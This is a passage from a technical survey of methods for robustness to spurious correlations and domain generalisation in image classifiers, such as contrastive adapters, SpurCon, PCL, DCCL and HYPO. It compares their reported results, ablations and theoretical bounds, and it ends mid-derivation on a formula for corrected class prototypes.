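Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, transform the frozen features $u$ with a small network called an adapter:

$$f(u) = W_2^\top \max(0,\, W_1^\top u)$$

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the middle layer has 128 units, and the adapter has about 1% as many parameters as a ResNet-50. The classifier compares the adapter's output for an image with one vector per class, which CLIP's text encoder computes from a phrase such as "photo of a [class name]". These vectors act as prototypes and, unlike class means, do not depend on which backgrounds are common in the training set, although they may still reflect the scenes that usually accompany a word in captions. Zero-shot classification, which compares the same vectors with the image features before the adapter transforms them, gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% with CLIP's ResNet-50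 and 25.7% with ViT-L/14, a larger vision transformer.

An ordinary adapter trains with cross-entropy against the class vectors. Zhang and Ré add a contrastive loss between images, and choose the images as follows:

- The anchor is a training image that zero-shot classification gets wrong.
- The positives are images of the same class that it gets right.
- The negatives come from the images of other classes whose frozen features are most similar to the anchor's.

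As in CnC, the predictions serve as guesses at the background. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré replaced the zero-shot predictions with clusters of the frozen features, which had given better validation results. The loss compares each positive only with the negatives, as in ε-SupInfoNCE with a margin of zero. Zhang and Ré also use the guesses in the cross-entropy term, repeating the wrongly predicted images within each class until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones.

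With the settings listed for Waterbirds, the rule for choosing negatives has no effect. The rule draws negatives from the 4,096 most similar images of the other class, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so the pool always contains the entire other class. CnC lost about six points on Waterbirds when it chose negatives this loosely.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. The balanced linear classifier is deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer refit from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), adapted to use inferred groups. Zhang and Ré tried balancing by subsampling and by repeating images, and the table shows the result with the higher worst-group accuracy.

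| | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Linear classifier | 7.9 / 93.5 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| Balanced linear classifier | 63.9 / 91.8 | 65.9 / 96.1 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 83.7 / 91.2 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
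| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

On CelebA, a linear classifier trained on data balanced with the same guesses scores within a point of the contrastive adapter, so the contrastive loss adds almost nothing there. On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter scores about 20 points higher than the balanced classifier. Part of that lead comes from the adapter itself, which reaches 78.4% on ViT-L/14 features with ordinary training. An adapter trained the ordinary way on the balanced data would isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, but the comparison does not include one.

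The 7.9% for a linear classifier on ResNet-50 features also looks low beside Darbinyan and colleagues' 60.2%. The two studies used differently pretrained encoders and different optimisers. Darbinyan and colleagues warn that stochastic gradient descent, which Zhang and Ré used, can find drastically different linear classifiers from those their own solver finds.

Contrastive adapters had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification on all nine benchmarks that Zhang and Ré tried, by 8.5 to 56.0 points. They did not always beat ordinary adapters. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose groups are similarly sized subtypes of each class, the ordinary adapter reached 70.7% with ResNet-50 features and the contrastive one reached 62.0%. Zhang and Ré conclude that their method suits data with spurious correlations better than balanced data.

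Training so few parameters clearly helps when data are scarce. With 100 Waterbirds training images, only one of them from the smallest group, the contrastive adapter beat a ResNet-50 trained with SSA by 42.6 points on the worst group. Some of this advantage must come from CLIP's much larger pretraining set. Training the adapter doesn't require group labels, but Zhang and Ré used them on the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

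### SpurCon

SpurCon, by Nadir and colleagues, replaces the guesses from a model's predictions with guesses from a few labelled images:

1. An expert labels the spurious attribute of 10 images for every combination of class and attribute, or 40 images for Waterbirds.
2. The frozen encoder turns these into features $z$. For each attribute value $s$, the method averages the features of its $N=20$ labelled images into an attribute prototype $\mu^{(s)}$.
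3. Every other training or validation image takes the attribute value whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to its features.
4. A small projection network trains on the frozen features with a weighted contrastive loss.
5. A logistic regression on the output of this network makes the final prediction.

Using equal numbers of images from each class removes class information from the attribute prototypes. In the two-coordinate example, with background strength $s$, the water prototype is the mean of $(1,s)$ and $(-1,s)$, or $(0,s)$, and the land prototype is $(0,-s)$. The nearest prototype then depends only on the background. But someone has to find the rare images first. Only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on land, so a person checking waterbirds at random would look through about 195 to find ten on land.

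The contrastive loss divides the positives $P(i)$ of an anchor into three sets, using the inferred attribute and an identifier such as the patient:

| Set | Class | Identifier | Spurious attribute | Weight $\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | same | same | different | 4 |
| $P_2$ | same | same | same | 2 |
| $P_3$ | same | different | either | 1 |

With $w_{ip}$ the softmax share from the SupCon formula, the loss for anchor $i$ is

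$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log w_{ip}$$

The division by $|P_k(i)|$ matters as much as the weights. Suppose a waterbird on water has 40 positives in its batch, of which one is its own species on land, 19 are its own species on water and 20 are other species. Plain SupCon gives each positive 1/40 of the total pull, while SpurCon gives the single bird on land 4/7 (57%).

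Nadir and colleagues tested the weights on synthetic images of shapes with one or two holes, where a striped or dotted background matched the class in 95% of training images. They used the true attribute labels, and the identifier was the shape's colour. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with plain SupCon and 60.3% with equal weights. Raising only the weight of $P_1$ gave 78.5%. Also raising the weight of $P_2$ above that of $P_3$ gave 80.7%, but this further gain was no larger than the variation between runs. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from emphasising pairs with different backgrounds.

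### Where the gain comes from

Nadir and colleagues then compared SpurCon with five alternatives on Waterbirds and two medical datasets. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, the task is to recognise a collapsed lung, and the spurious attribute is a support device such as a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. By the inferred labels, about 98% of the collapsed lungs in the training set appear with a device, and about 98% of the normal scans appear without one. ISIC 2020 contains skin images, with malignancy as the label and a ruler in the picture as the spurious attribute. They encoded both medical datasets with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. The reweighted logistic regression in the table weights each training image in inverse proportion to the size of its inferred group.

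| Worst-group / average accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1 / 89.0 | 35.6 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 98.2 |
| Reweighted logistic regression | 79.4 / 88.6 | 71.0 / 80.0 | 58.6 / 74.8 |
| JTT | 84.5 / 89.1 | 57.3 / 71.1 | 51.0 / 91.4 |
| DFR | 82.2 / 87.2 | 58.6 / 69.3 | 26.9 / 61.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 77.7 / 86.1 | 50.8 / 67.2 | 24.6 / 68.3 |
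| SpurCon | 87.1 / 94.5 | 73.0 / 80.7 | 65.0 / 80.3 |

SpurCon has the highest worst-group accuracy on every dataset. On CheXpert, however, reweighting the logistic regression alone accounts for 35.4 of SpurCon's 37.4-point gain. SpurCon's final classifier applies the same reweighting on the medical datasets, so the projection network, trained with the contrastive loss, adds the other 2.0 points. That difference is hard to distinguish from chance, because the test groups have 416 to 844 scans, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.2 points for one group's accuracy, although testing both methods on the same scans makes the difference somewhat more reliable.

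The frozen BiomedCLIP features must therefore already separate collapsed lungs from devices well enough for a linear classifier. The ordinary classifier lacked a balanced training set, and the attribute prototypes supplied the groups needed to balance it. SpurCon's labelling method is thus its most useful part on CheXpert, and it would work equally well with group DRO or any other method that needs groups.

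In ISIC 2020, only 115 of the 6,345 test images are malignant, so a classifier that calls everything benign scores 98.2%, the same as the ordinary logistic regression's average accuracy. The regression's worst-group accuracy of zero therefore reflects the rarity of the disease more than reliance on rulers. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the decision threshold, supports this reading. It is the probability that a random malignant image receives a higher score than a random benign one. It was 86.3% for the ordinary logistic regression and 84.8% for SpurCon, so contrastive training did not improve the ranking. Moving the ordinary classifier's threshold might have recovered much of SpurCon's gain.

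Patient identifiers may also matter less on these datasets than the design suggests. For the medical data, Nadir and colleagues filled each batch evenly from the inferred groups instead of placing images of one patient together, so a batch may contain few pairs of images that share a patient and diagnosis but differ in the attribute. On ISIC 2020, raising the weight of such pairs from 4 to 50,000 changed worst-group validation accuracy only from 67.5% to 67.7%. Nadir and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of weights, but the same result would also occur if most batches contained no such pairs.

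SpurCon depends more on the accuracy of the inferred attribute. The attribute prototypes had an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on CheXpert, but 80.9% on ISIC 2020. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted a further 20% of the inferred labels on ISIC 2020, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below the 58.6% that the reweighted logistic regression reached with uncorrupted labels.

The strongest evidence for the contrastive loss comes from Waterbirds, where SpurCon beat the reweighted logistic regression by 7.7 points in the worst group and 5.9 points on average, without weighting its final classifier.

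### Differences between the compared methods

The method has an advantage on Waterbirds because it uses each bird's species as the identifier. Species determines the class, so it is a finer version of the label, and no competing method received it. Pulling together birds of one species on different backgrounds teaches the projection network to recognise the species as well as to ignore the background. Nadir and colleagues note that the loss also works without identifiers, but their Waterbirds comparison does not show how accurate the method would be without them.

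The methods also used different encoders. JTT and DFR trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, while the contrastive adapters used ordinary CLIP even for X-rays and skin images. Zhang and Ré had warned that frozen features may be insufficient when the task differs greatly from the pretraining data. The 22-point gap between SpurCon and contrastive adapters on CheXpert may therefore come more from SpurCon's BiomedCLIP encoder than from its loss. The choice of encoder alone can also make a large difference on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network, and cites an earlier result of 89.3% with a vision transformer.

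The methods also got their group information from different sources. SpurCon and the reweighted logistic regression used expert-labelled images, JTT and the contrastive adapters inferred groups with their original procedures, and DFR used the groups inferred by the adapters' procedure. DFR normally refits on true group labels, so its 82.2% on Waterbirds is not its usual result.

The contrastive adapters did worse here than in the paper that introduced them. Nadir and colleagues measured 77.7% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while Zhang and Ré had reported 83.7% with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with ViT-L/14. SpurCon leads by 9.4 points over the 77.7% result but by only 0.2 over the 86.9% result. Zhang and Ré tuned on true validation groups and Nadir and colleagues on inferred ones, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

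The simplest baseline may also be too low. Nadir and colleagues standardised the features before every logistic regression, a step that lowered the result by about 10 points in Holstege and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment. Zhang and Ré's linear classifier on ViT-L/14 features reached 65.9%, nearly eight points more than the 58.1% that Nadir and colleagues obtained from features with the same number of dimensions. Checking how much of SpurCon's gain remains after whitening the CLIP features would take little compute.

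Later comparisons can obscure such differences. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) list contrastive adapters in a single row, at 86.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. The first figure comes from ViT-L/14 and the second from ResNet-50, and neither encoder reached both. Their own method has no contrastive loss. It adds trainable vectors to the input of a frozen vision transformer, infers groups, and removes directions that predict the background from the class features. It reached 90.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 75.0% for ordinary training of the same kind. Group DRO with groups from XRM accounted for 11 of the roughly 16 points gained.

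## Contrast and prototypes across known training domains

CnC and SpurCon must infer the backgrounds of the images they compare. In domain generalisation, the domain of every training image is known, so a loss can pull the representations of a dog photograph and a dog sketch together without this inference. This should remove the features that distinguish photographs from sketches and keep those that dogs share. However, a domain label identifies an image's source, not its spurious attributes. If most dogs stand on grass in every domain, pairing images across domains does not remove the features that represent grass.

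### Positives without negatives

Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, use only positives, because they find that negatives often make training unstable unless the batch happens to contain useful ones. For each image with features $z_i$, their method picks another image of the same class at random from the batch, with features $z_j$, and adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|z_i - g(z_j)\|^2$$

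where $g$ is a small two-layer network. A second penalty replaces $g(z_j)$ with the blend $\gamma\,g(z_i)+(1-\gamma)\,g(z_j)$, where $\gamma$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is a form of mixup, a technique that trains on weighted averages of two examples, except that both examples here belong to the same class. Kim and colleagues apply the penalties to the features and to the class scores, and add them to the cross-entropy.

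A loss that uses only positive pairs has a useless solution in which every image has the same features. Cross-entropy discourages this because minimising it requires the classes to differ. Kim and colleagues add an extra layer, $g$, as further protection, following self-supervised methods that use one to avoid collapse. They also found that the penalties dominated training after the initial stage, so they multiply the feature penalty by the cross-entropy whenever the cross-entropy is below one. For example, a cross-entropy of 0.1 reduces the penalty to a tenth.

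The loss uses random pairs from the same class, so it doesn't need domain labels. If a batch contains three domains in equal numbers, about two thirds of the pairs combine images from different domains. On PACS with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the usual ResNet-50, mean accuracy over 20 runs per test domain rose from 81.1% to 83.6%. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points on sketches but only 0.6 on photographs.

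Without $g$, this loss pulls features in the same average direction as a prototype at the class mean, but its individual steps vary much more. The average squared distance between two random members of a class is twice their average squared distance to the class mean. Suppose a class has one image in each of three domains, at −3, 0 and 3 on a style coordinate. Two random draws with replacement have an average squared distance of 12, while the average squared distance to the mean is 6. Depending on its positive, the image at 3 has to move 0, 3 or 6 units. The average is 3, which is its distance from the mean.

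### When matching by class is not enough

MatchDG, a causal matching method that Mahajan, Tople and Sharma proposed in 2021, addresses a weakness of pairing examples by class alone. The causal features, which determine the label, can vary within a class. If one training domain contains mostly terriers and another mostly greyhounds, a loss that makes the representations of dogs in both domains similar will penalise features that describe the breed, even if they help to recognise a dog.

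Matching by class can even favour using a spurious feature. Suppose a causal feature averages 1 for dogs in the first domain and 3 in the second, while a spurious feature averages 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Their sum averages 4 in both domains, so by this measure it is more stable than the causal feature. In a third domain, where the causal feature averages 2 and the spurious feature averages 0, the sum averages 2 instead of 4.

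Comparing images that share the causal feature avoids this error. If two dogs from different domains both have a causal value of 2 and each has its domain's average spurious value, the sums are 5 and 3. The difference comes only from the spurious part, so the loss can penalise it. Such pairs are hard to find because datasets rarely label causal features. SpurCon's identifiers serve a similar purpose when they pair birds of one species on different backgrounds.

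### Class proxies instead of pairs

Yao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *PCL*, object to pairing images across domains at all. They report that SupCon and similar losses are not effective for domain generalisation, and argue that the gaps between domains are so large that pulling pairs across them tends to harm generalisation. Their remedy is to compare each image with proxies, which are learned vectors that each stand for a class, instead of with other images. The simplest loss of this kind is

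$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot w_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_i\cdot w_k/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, $w_k$ is the proxy of class $k$ and all vectors have length one. It is the ordinary cross-entropy of a last layer whose inputs and weights have been scaled to length one, so it is closer to ordinary training than SupCon is.

Proxies that lie near the class means pull an anchor in much the same direction as pairwise losses do on average. SupCon's attraction term and squared distances between pairs both pull the anchor towards the mean of its positives. If proxies do better, lower noise is therefore a more plausible explanation. In a batch of 96 images spread evenly over three domains and the 65 classes of OfficeHome, an anchor has on average only one positive from another domain. That single image determines the direction of the pull across domains, whereas a proxy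 combines information from many earlier batches. The losses also differ in their denominators, because SupCon's includes all of the anchor's positives and so makes them compete with each other.

Part of PCL's published accuracy comes from its optimiser. Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *HYPO*, point out that the original PACS result relied on SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps. When they retrained PCL without SWAD, accuracy was 86.3% instead of 88.7%. SWAD with ordinary cross-entropy reaches 88.1% on PACS, so adding the proxy loss to SWAD gains 0.6 points. The gain is 1.0 points on OfficeHome, but on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, adding the loss lowers accuracy by about a point.

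### Connecting the training domains

In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) agree that contrastive learning can fail in this setting, but they think it fails because nothing connects a class's images in one domain to its images in another. Their method, domain-connecting contrastive learning (DCCL), keeps the contrastive pairs and tries to create these connections.

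They take the idea of connection from a theory of self-supervised learning. Two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ are connected if some random alteration $a_i$ of the first gives the same result as some alteration $a_j$ of the second. If training makes the features $f$ of every image equal to those of its altered copies, then

$$f(x_i) = f(a_i(x_i)) = f(a_j(x_j)) = f(x_j)$$

Chains of such connections extend the equality to more distant images, so a class whose images are all connected has zero variance in feature space. But ordinary alterations such as cropping and changing colours cannot turn a photograph into a sketch, so they leave the domains separate. Wei and colleagues construct a case in which an encoder minimises the self-supervised loss on one domain and leads to 0% accuracy on another. They acknowledge that complete connection and perfect alignment are unrealistic assumptions. The theorem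 also covers only the images available for training, so it does not extend to an unseen domain.

DCCL has four components:

1. **Stronger alterations.** It increases the random changes in colour, so that copies of different images overlap more.
2. **Positives from any domain.** The positive is an altered image of the anchor's class, whichever domain it comes from.
3. **Anchoring to the pretrained network.** Half of the time, the positive is instead the representation of the anchor image by a frozen copy of the pretrained network.
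4. **A transformation loss.** A small variational network, which passes its input through a random intermediate vector, predicts the pretrained features from the current ones at four depths of the encoder. The loss is the squared prediction error plus a term that keeps the intermediate vector close to a fixed distribution.

The first three components shape the contrastive loss. DCCL adds this loss and the transformation loss to the cross-entropy, with weights of 1 and 0.05 in the best setting on OfficeHome.

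Components 3 and 4 address the domain left out of training. Wei and colleagues observed that a pretrained network spreads the images of a class widely but keeps the training and test domains connected, while fine-tuning with ERM separates them. To measure this, they link two images of the same class when the distance between their features is below a threshold, then find the smallest threshold that connects the whole class. They express this threshold in standard deviations above the average distance, and a lower value means the class is better connected. The value rises from 0.54 for the pretrained network to 1.37 after ERM on PACS, and from 0.49 to 2.85 on OfficeHome. The measure is sensitive to outliers, because one isolated image can determine the threshold for its class.

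The table gives their results on OfficeHome, averaged over the four test domains. "Cross-domain contrast" means components 1 and 2 together.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.6 |
| Self-supervised contrast only | 68.9 |
| Cross-domain contrast only | 71.8 |
| Anchoring only | 72.3 |
| Transformation loss only | 72.0 |
| Cross-domain contrast and anchoring | 72.9 |
| Cross-domain contrast and transformation loss | 72.6 |
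| Anchoring and transformation loss | 73.1 |
| Everything except stronger alterations | 73.0 |
| Full method | 73.5 |

The baseline matches the published SWAD figures in every test domain, so it already includes weight averaging. ERM without weight averaging scores 67.6%, which is 5.9 points below DCCL. About half of that gap therefore comes from SWAD.

Most of the rest comes from the pretrained network. On OfficeHome, anchoring and the transformation loss together reach 73.1%, and adding cross-domain contrast raises this by only 0.4 points. The stronger alterations alone can account for that difference, since removing them lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. Positives from other domains therefore make no measurable difference on OfficeHome once the other components are in place. On VLCS, removing cross-domain contrast lowers accuracy by 0.6 points and removing anchoring lowers it by 0.7, but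 the full method improves on SWAD by only 0.9 points.

Cross-domain positives improved accuracy on OfficeHome when the contrastive loss was used without help from the pretrained features, contrary to the argument of Yao and colleagues. With positives only from the anchor's own domain, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as the baseline. It rose to 71.8% with positives from any domain and to 71.9% with positives only from other domains. PCL with SWAD scores 71.6% on the same benchmark, so proxies and pairs perform about equally well. However, OfficeHome has no separate domain of sketches. PACS has one, so the same comparison there would probably test Yao and colleagues' argument under a larger gap between domains.

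Three further results suggest that DCCL works mainly by preserving pretrained features. When Wei and colleagues kept only 5% of the training labels, DCCL's lead over SWAD grew from 2.9 points to 11.1, as one would expect if the pretrained features substitute for missing data. When they anchored a ResNet-18 to features from a pretrained ResNet-50 instead of its own, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.6%. With a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, DCCL's lead over PCL was 9.3 points, compared with 1.9 with the usual ResNet-50.

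### Prototypes on a sphere

HYPO, the method of Bai and colleagues, returns to prototypes but replaces learned proxies with moving averages. It scales every feature vector to length one, which places it on the surface of a sphere, and keeps one prototype $\mu_c$ for each class. Whenever an image of class $c$ with features $z$ appears in training, the prototype becomes

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z}{\|\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z\|}$$

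With $\alpha=0.95$, the value they use, the latest 14 images of a class carry about half the weight in its prototype. The prototype therefore closely tracks changes in the encoder, and it also reflects whichever domains those images came from.

The loss has two terms. The first, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}$, is the proxy loss above with $\mu_k$ in place of $w_k$, and pulls each image towards its class prototype. The second pushes the $C$ prototypes apart:

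$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/\tau)$$

Bai and colleagues show that if the prototypes could move freely, the separation term would be lowest when every pair had a cosine similarity of $-1/(C-1)$, provided that the feature space has at least $C-1$ dimensions. For the seven classes of PACS, that is −0.17. By Jensen's inequality, the term has a lower bound that depends on the length of the sum of all prototypes, and this bound is lowest when they sum to zero. In training, the prototypes are averages of features, so the separation term can influence the encoder only through the images in those averages.

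The first term also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose the features of class $c$ follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart on the sphere of the normal distribution, with density proportional to $\exp(\mu_c\cdot z/\tau)$. If all classes are equally common and equally concentrated, the softmax in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}$ gives the probability that an image with features $z$ belongs to each class. A lower temperature $\tau$ corresponds to more tightly concentrated classes. At test time, HYPO assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype.

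When there are several training domains, HYPO adds individual images from the anchor's domain but other classes to the denominator of the first term, such as a painted elephant when the anchor is a painted dog. The encoder cannot tell the two apart by style, so it has to use other features. CnC similarly uses negatives that share the anchor's predicted background. HYPO's loss uses domain labels only to select these images.

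Bai and colleagues tested each choice on PACS:

| Accuracy on the held-out domain (%) | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO | 87.2 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Without the separation term | 86.2 | 81.2 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| Without same-domain negatives | 87.8 | 82.9 | 98.2 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| Learned prototypes instead of averages | 88.0 | 80.7 | 97.5 | 80.7 | 86.7 |
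| PCL, same optimiser | 88.0 | 78.8 | 98.1 | 80.3 | 86.3 |

The moving average makes the largest difference. With learned prototypes instead, HYPO loses most of its lead over PCL, scoring only 0.4 points higher. The separation term adds 0.8 points, perhaps because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}$ already pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes. Same-domain negatives raise accuracy on sketches by 3.1 points but lower it slightly in the other three domains. The mean gain of 0.4 points is no larger than the standard error that Bai and colleagues report for the full method over three runs. With SWAD, HYPO's lead over PCL shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.3.

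### A bound on the error in unseen domains

Bai and colleagues also try to explain why pulling features towards prototypes should help in a new domain. They measure how much the features $\phi$ of a class differ between the domains in a set $\mathcal{E}$ by the within-class variation

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \max_y\,\sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}}\;\rho\big(P(\phi^e\mid y),\,P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\big)$$

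where $\rho$ is a distance between distributions and $\phi^e$ denotes the features in domain $e$. The bound uses $\mathcal{V}^{\text{sup}}$, the largest variation after projecting the features onto any single direction.

The argument combines two theorems. In the first, which Ye and colleagues proved in 2021, the error is the gap between the worst expected loss in any domain and the worst in a training domain. With $d$ the number of feature dimensions, the theorem states

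$$\text{err}(f)\le O\!\left(s\big(\mathcal{V}^{\text{sup}}(h,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\big)^{\frac{\alpha^2}{(\alpha+d)^2}}\right)$$

Here $h$ denotes the features, $\alpha$ now describes how smooth their distribution is, and the function $s$ limits how much larger the variation can be across all domains than across the training domains. A small right-hand side means the classifier does not do much worse in a new domain than in its worst training domain, though it could still do badly in both.

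The second theorem, by Bai and colleagues, connects this variation to HYPO's loss. If the average cosine similarity between the $N$ training images and their prototypes is at least $1-\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathcal{V}^{\text{sup}}(h,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\le O\!\left(\epsilon^{1/3}+\Big(\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N}\Big)^{1/6}+R^{1/3}\right)$$

where $R$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the network could fit random noise. Their proof proceeds from the average image to each combination of class and domain:

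1. The average similarity on new images from the training domains is at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ adds the terms for sample size and complexity to $\epsilon$.
2. With $C$ classes and $E$ domains, all combinations equally common, the average similarity in any one combination is at least $1-CE\gamma$. The worst case is that all of the misalignment lies in that combination.
3. For vectors of length one, the squared distance to the prototype is two minus twice the similarity, so its average in each combination is at most $2CE\gamma$. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the share of images far from the prototype.
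4. If most images of a class lie near the same prototype in both domains, the two distributions must be close. Their distance is at most $10(CE\gamma)^{1/3}$.

The last step uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The second bound is uninformative at realistic values. Bai and colleagues measured $\epsilon=0.06$ on PACS, which has seven classes and three training domains in each run. Even without the other two terms, $CE\gamma$ is 1.26 and the bound is 10.8, although projections of unit vectors are at most 2 apart. Part of the looseness comes from the proof, since adding the two domains' average distances from the prototype gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2CE\gamma}$, or 3.2. If the misalignment were the same in every combination of class and domain, the bound would be 0.69, so most of the problem lies in the worst-case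 assumption of step 2.

The first bound has a similar problem. HYPO's features have 512 dimensions on PACS, so with $\alpha=1$ the exponent is about 0.000004. Even if $s$ left a variation of 0.01 unchanged, raising it to that power would give 0.99998. The exponent reaches a quarter only when $\alpha$ is 512, which requires an extremely smooth distribution. The theorem also assumes that the features have a density in the full space, but HYPO's features cannot have one because they are vectors of length one, which lie on a surface without volume.

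The two theorems also use different distances. Ye and colleagues' theorem, as Bai and colleagues restate it, uses total variation, which compares the probabilities of events and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. The second theorem uses the Wasserstein distance. If all features equal 0 in one domain and 0.001 in another, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 but the total variation is 1, its maximum. A small Wasserstein distance in the second theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a small total variation in the first. The theory gives a reason to reduce the differences between domains within each class, but it does not predict how much accuracy HYPO will gain.

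### A cue that is stable in every training domain

The theory depends on two further assumptions that can fail under a spurious correlation. One is that all combinations of class and domain are equally common, which Bai and colleagues justify by saying that they do not consider spurious correlations. If the two backgrounds in Waterbirds were domains, waterbirds on land would be 1.2% of the images. Their features could all point in the opposite direction to their prototype and lower the average similarity by just 0.023, so an average of 0.94, as on PACS, would not rule this out.

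The other assumption is that the problem is learnable, which has a precise meaning here. A function $s$ must exist with $s(0)=0$ such that every feature that separates the classes well enough in the training domains satisfies

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}})\le s\big(\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\big)$$

A feature with no variation across the training domains must then have none in any other domain.

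In one version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. The proportion of images with label 1 that are green is the same in both training domains, so the colour feature's variation across them is zero. Colour also separates the two classes, with a total variation of 0.8 between them. Its variation within a class across all three domains is also 0.8. The condition would therefore require $s(0)\ge0.8$, which contradicts $s(0)=0$, so the problem isn't learnable in this sense and the theorem gives no guarantee.

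Pairing across domains doesn't help here. Given the label, a positive from the other training domain has the anchor's colour with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, the same as a positive from the anchor's own domain. SelfReg, PCL and DCCL have the same limitation, because the training data contains no evidence that colour is unreliable.

HYPO's loss can favour the shortcut even when the shortcut's relation to the label differs between training domains. In the original Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two training domains, averaging 85%, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Suppose the encoder can output only one of these features, as 1 or −1, and the prototypes are 1 and −1. Pooled over the domains, the average similarity to the correct prototype is $0.85-0.15=0.70$ with colour and $0.75-0.25=0.50$ with shape, so the first term of the loss is lower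 with colour. That term measures the spread of all images around their prototypes, including differences within a domain, and does not separately penalise differences between domains.

### Learning without class labels

In unsupervised domain generalisation, the training images have domain labels but no class labels, so a contrastive loss cannot pair a sketched dog with a photographed one. Its positives are altered copies of the same image, and *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that such alterations can hardly turn a sketch into a photograph. The positives therefore stay within one domain. Because style helps separate them from negatives in other domains, the loss encourages the encoder to keep style.

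DomCLP, the method of Lee and colleagues, is designed for training across known domains without class labels. Their analysis supports drawing negatives only from the anchor's own domain, which removes the incentive to separate images by domain but does not by itself bring sketches and photographs of dogs together. HYPO can do that because it uses class labels to assign both to the same prototype. A method without class labels needs another way to connect images across domains.

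## Several prototypes per class and corrections to the class mean

A plain class mean lies closer to the majority group. With 95% of waterbirds on water, the waterbird prototype in the worked example was $(1,0.9s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the background. HYPO's moving averages have the same weakness when group sizes are unequal.

### Weighting the groups equally

The simplest correction averages the features within each group and then gives the group means equal weight:

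$$\tilde\mu_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_k|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}_k}\bar z_g$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_k$ is the set of groups in class $k$, and $\bar z_g$ is the mean feature vector of group $g$. For waterbirds, the average of the group means $(1,s)$ and $(1,-s)$ is $(1,0)$, however rare waterbirds on land are.

The corrected mean is noisier because the 56 waterbirds on land now determine half of it. If the features vary equally within both groups, its variance is about five times that of the plain mean of all 1,113 waterbirds, the same as for a plain mean of 213 images. This could be one reason not to balance the groups exactly. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work on example weighting where exact group balance was sometimes not the best choice.

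Wrong group labels bring the bias back. Let $p$ be the share of truly conflicting examples in the pseudo-group labelled conflicting, and $r$ their share in the pseudo-group labelled aligned. The background coordinate of the waterbird prototype is then

$$s\,(1-p-r)$$

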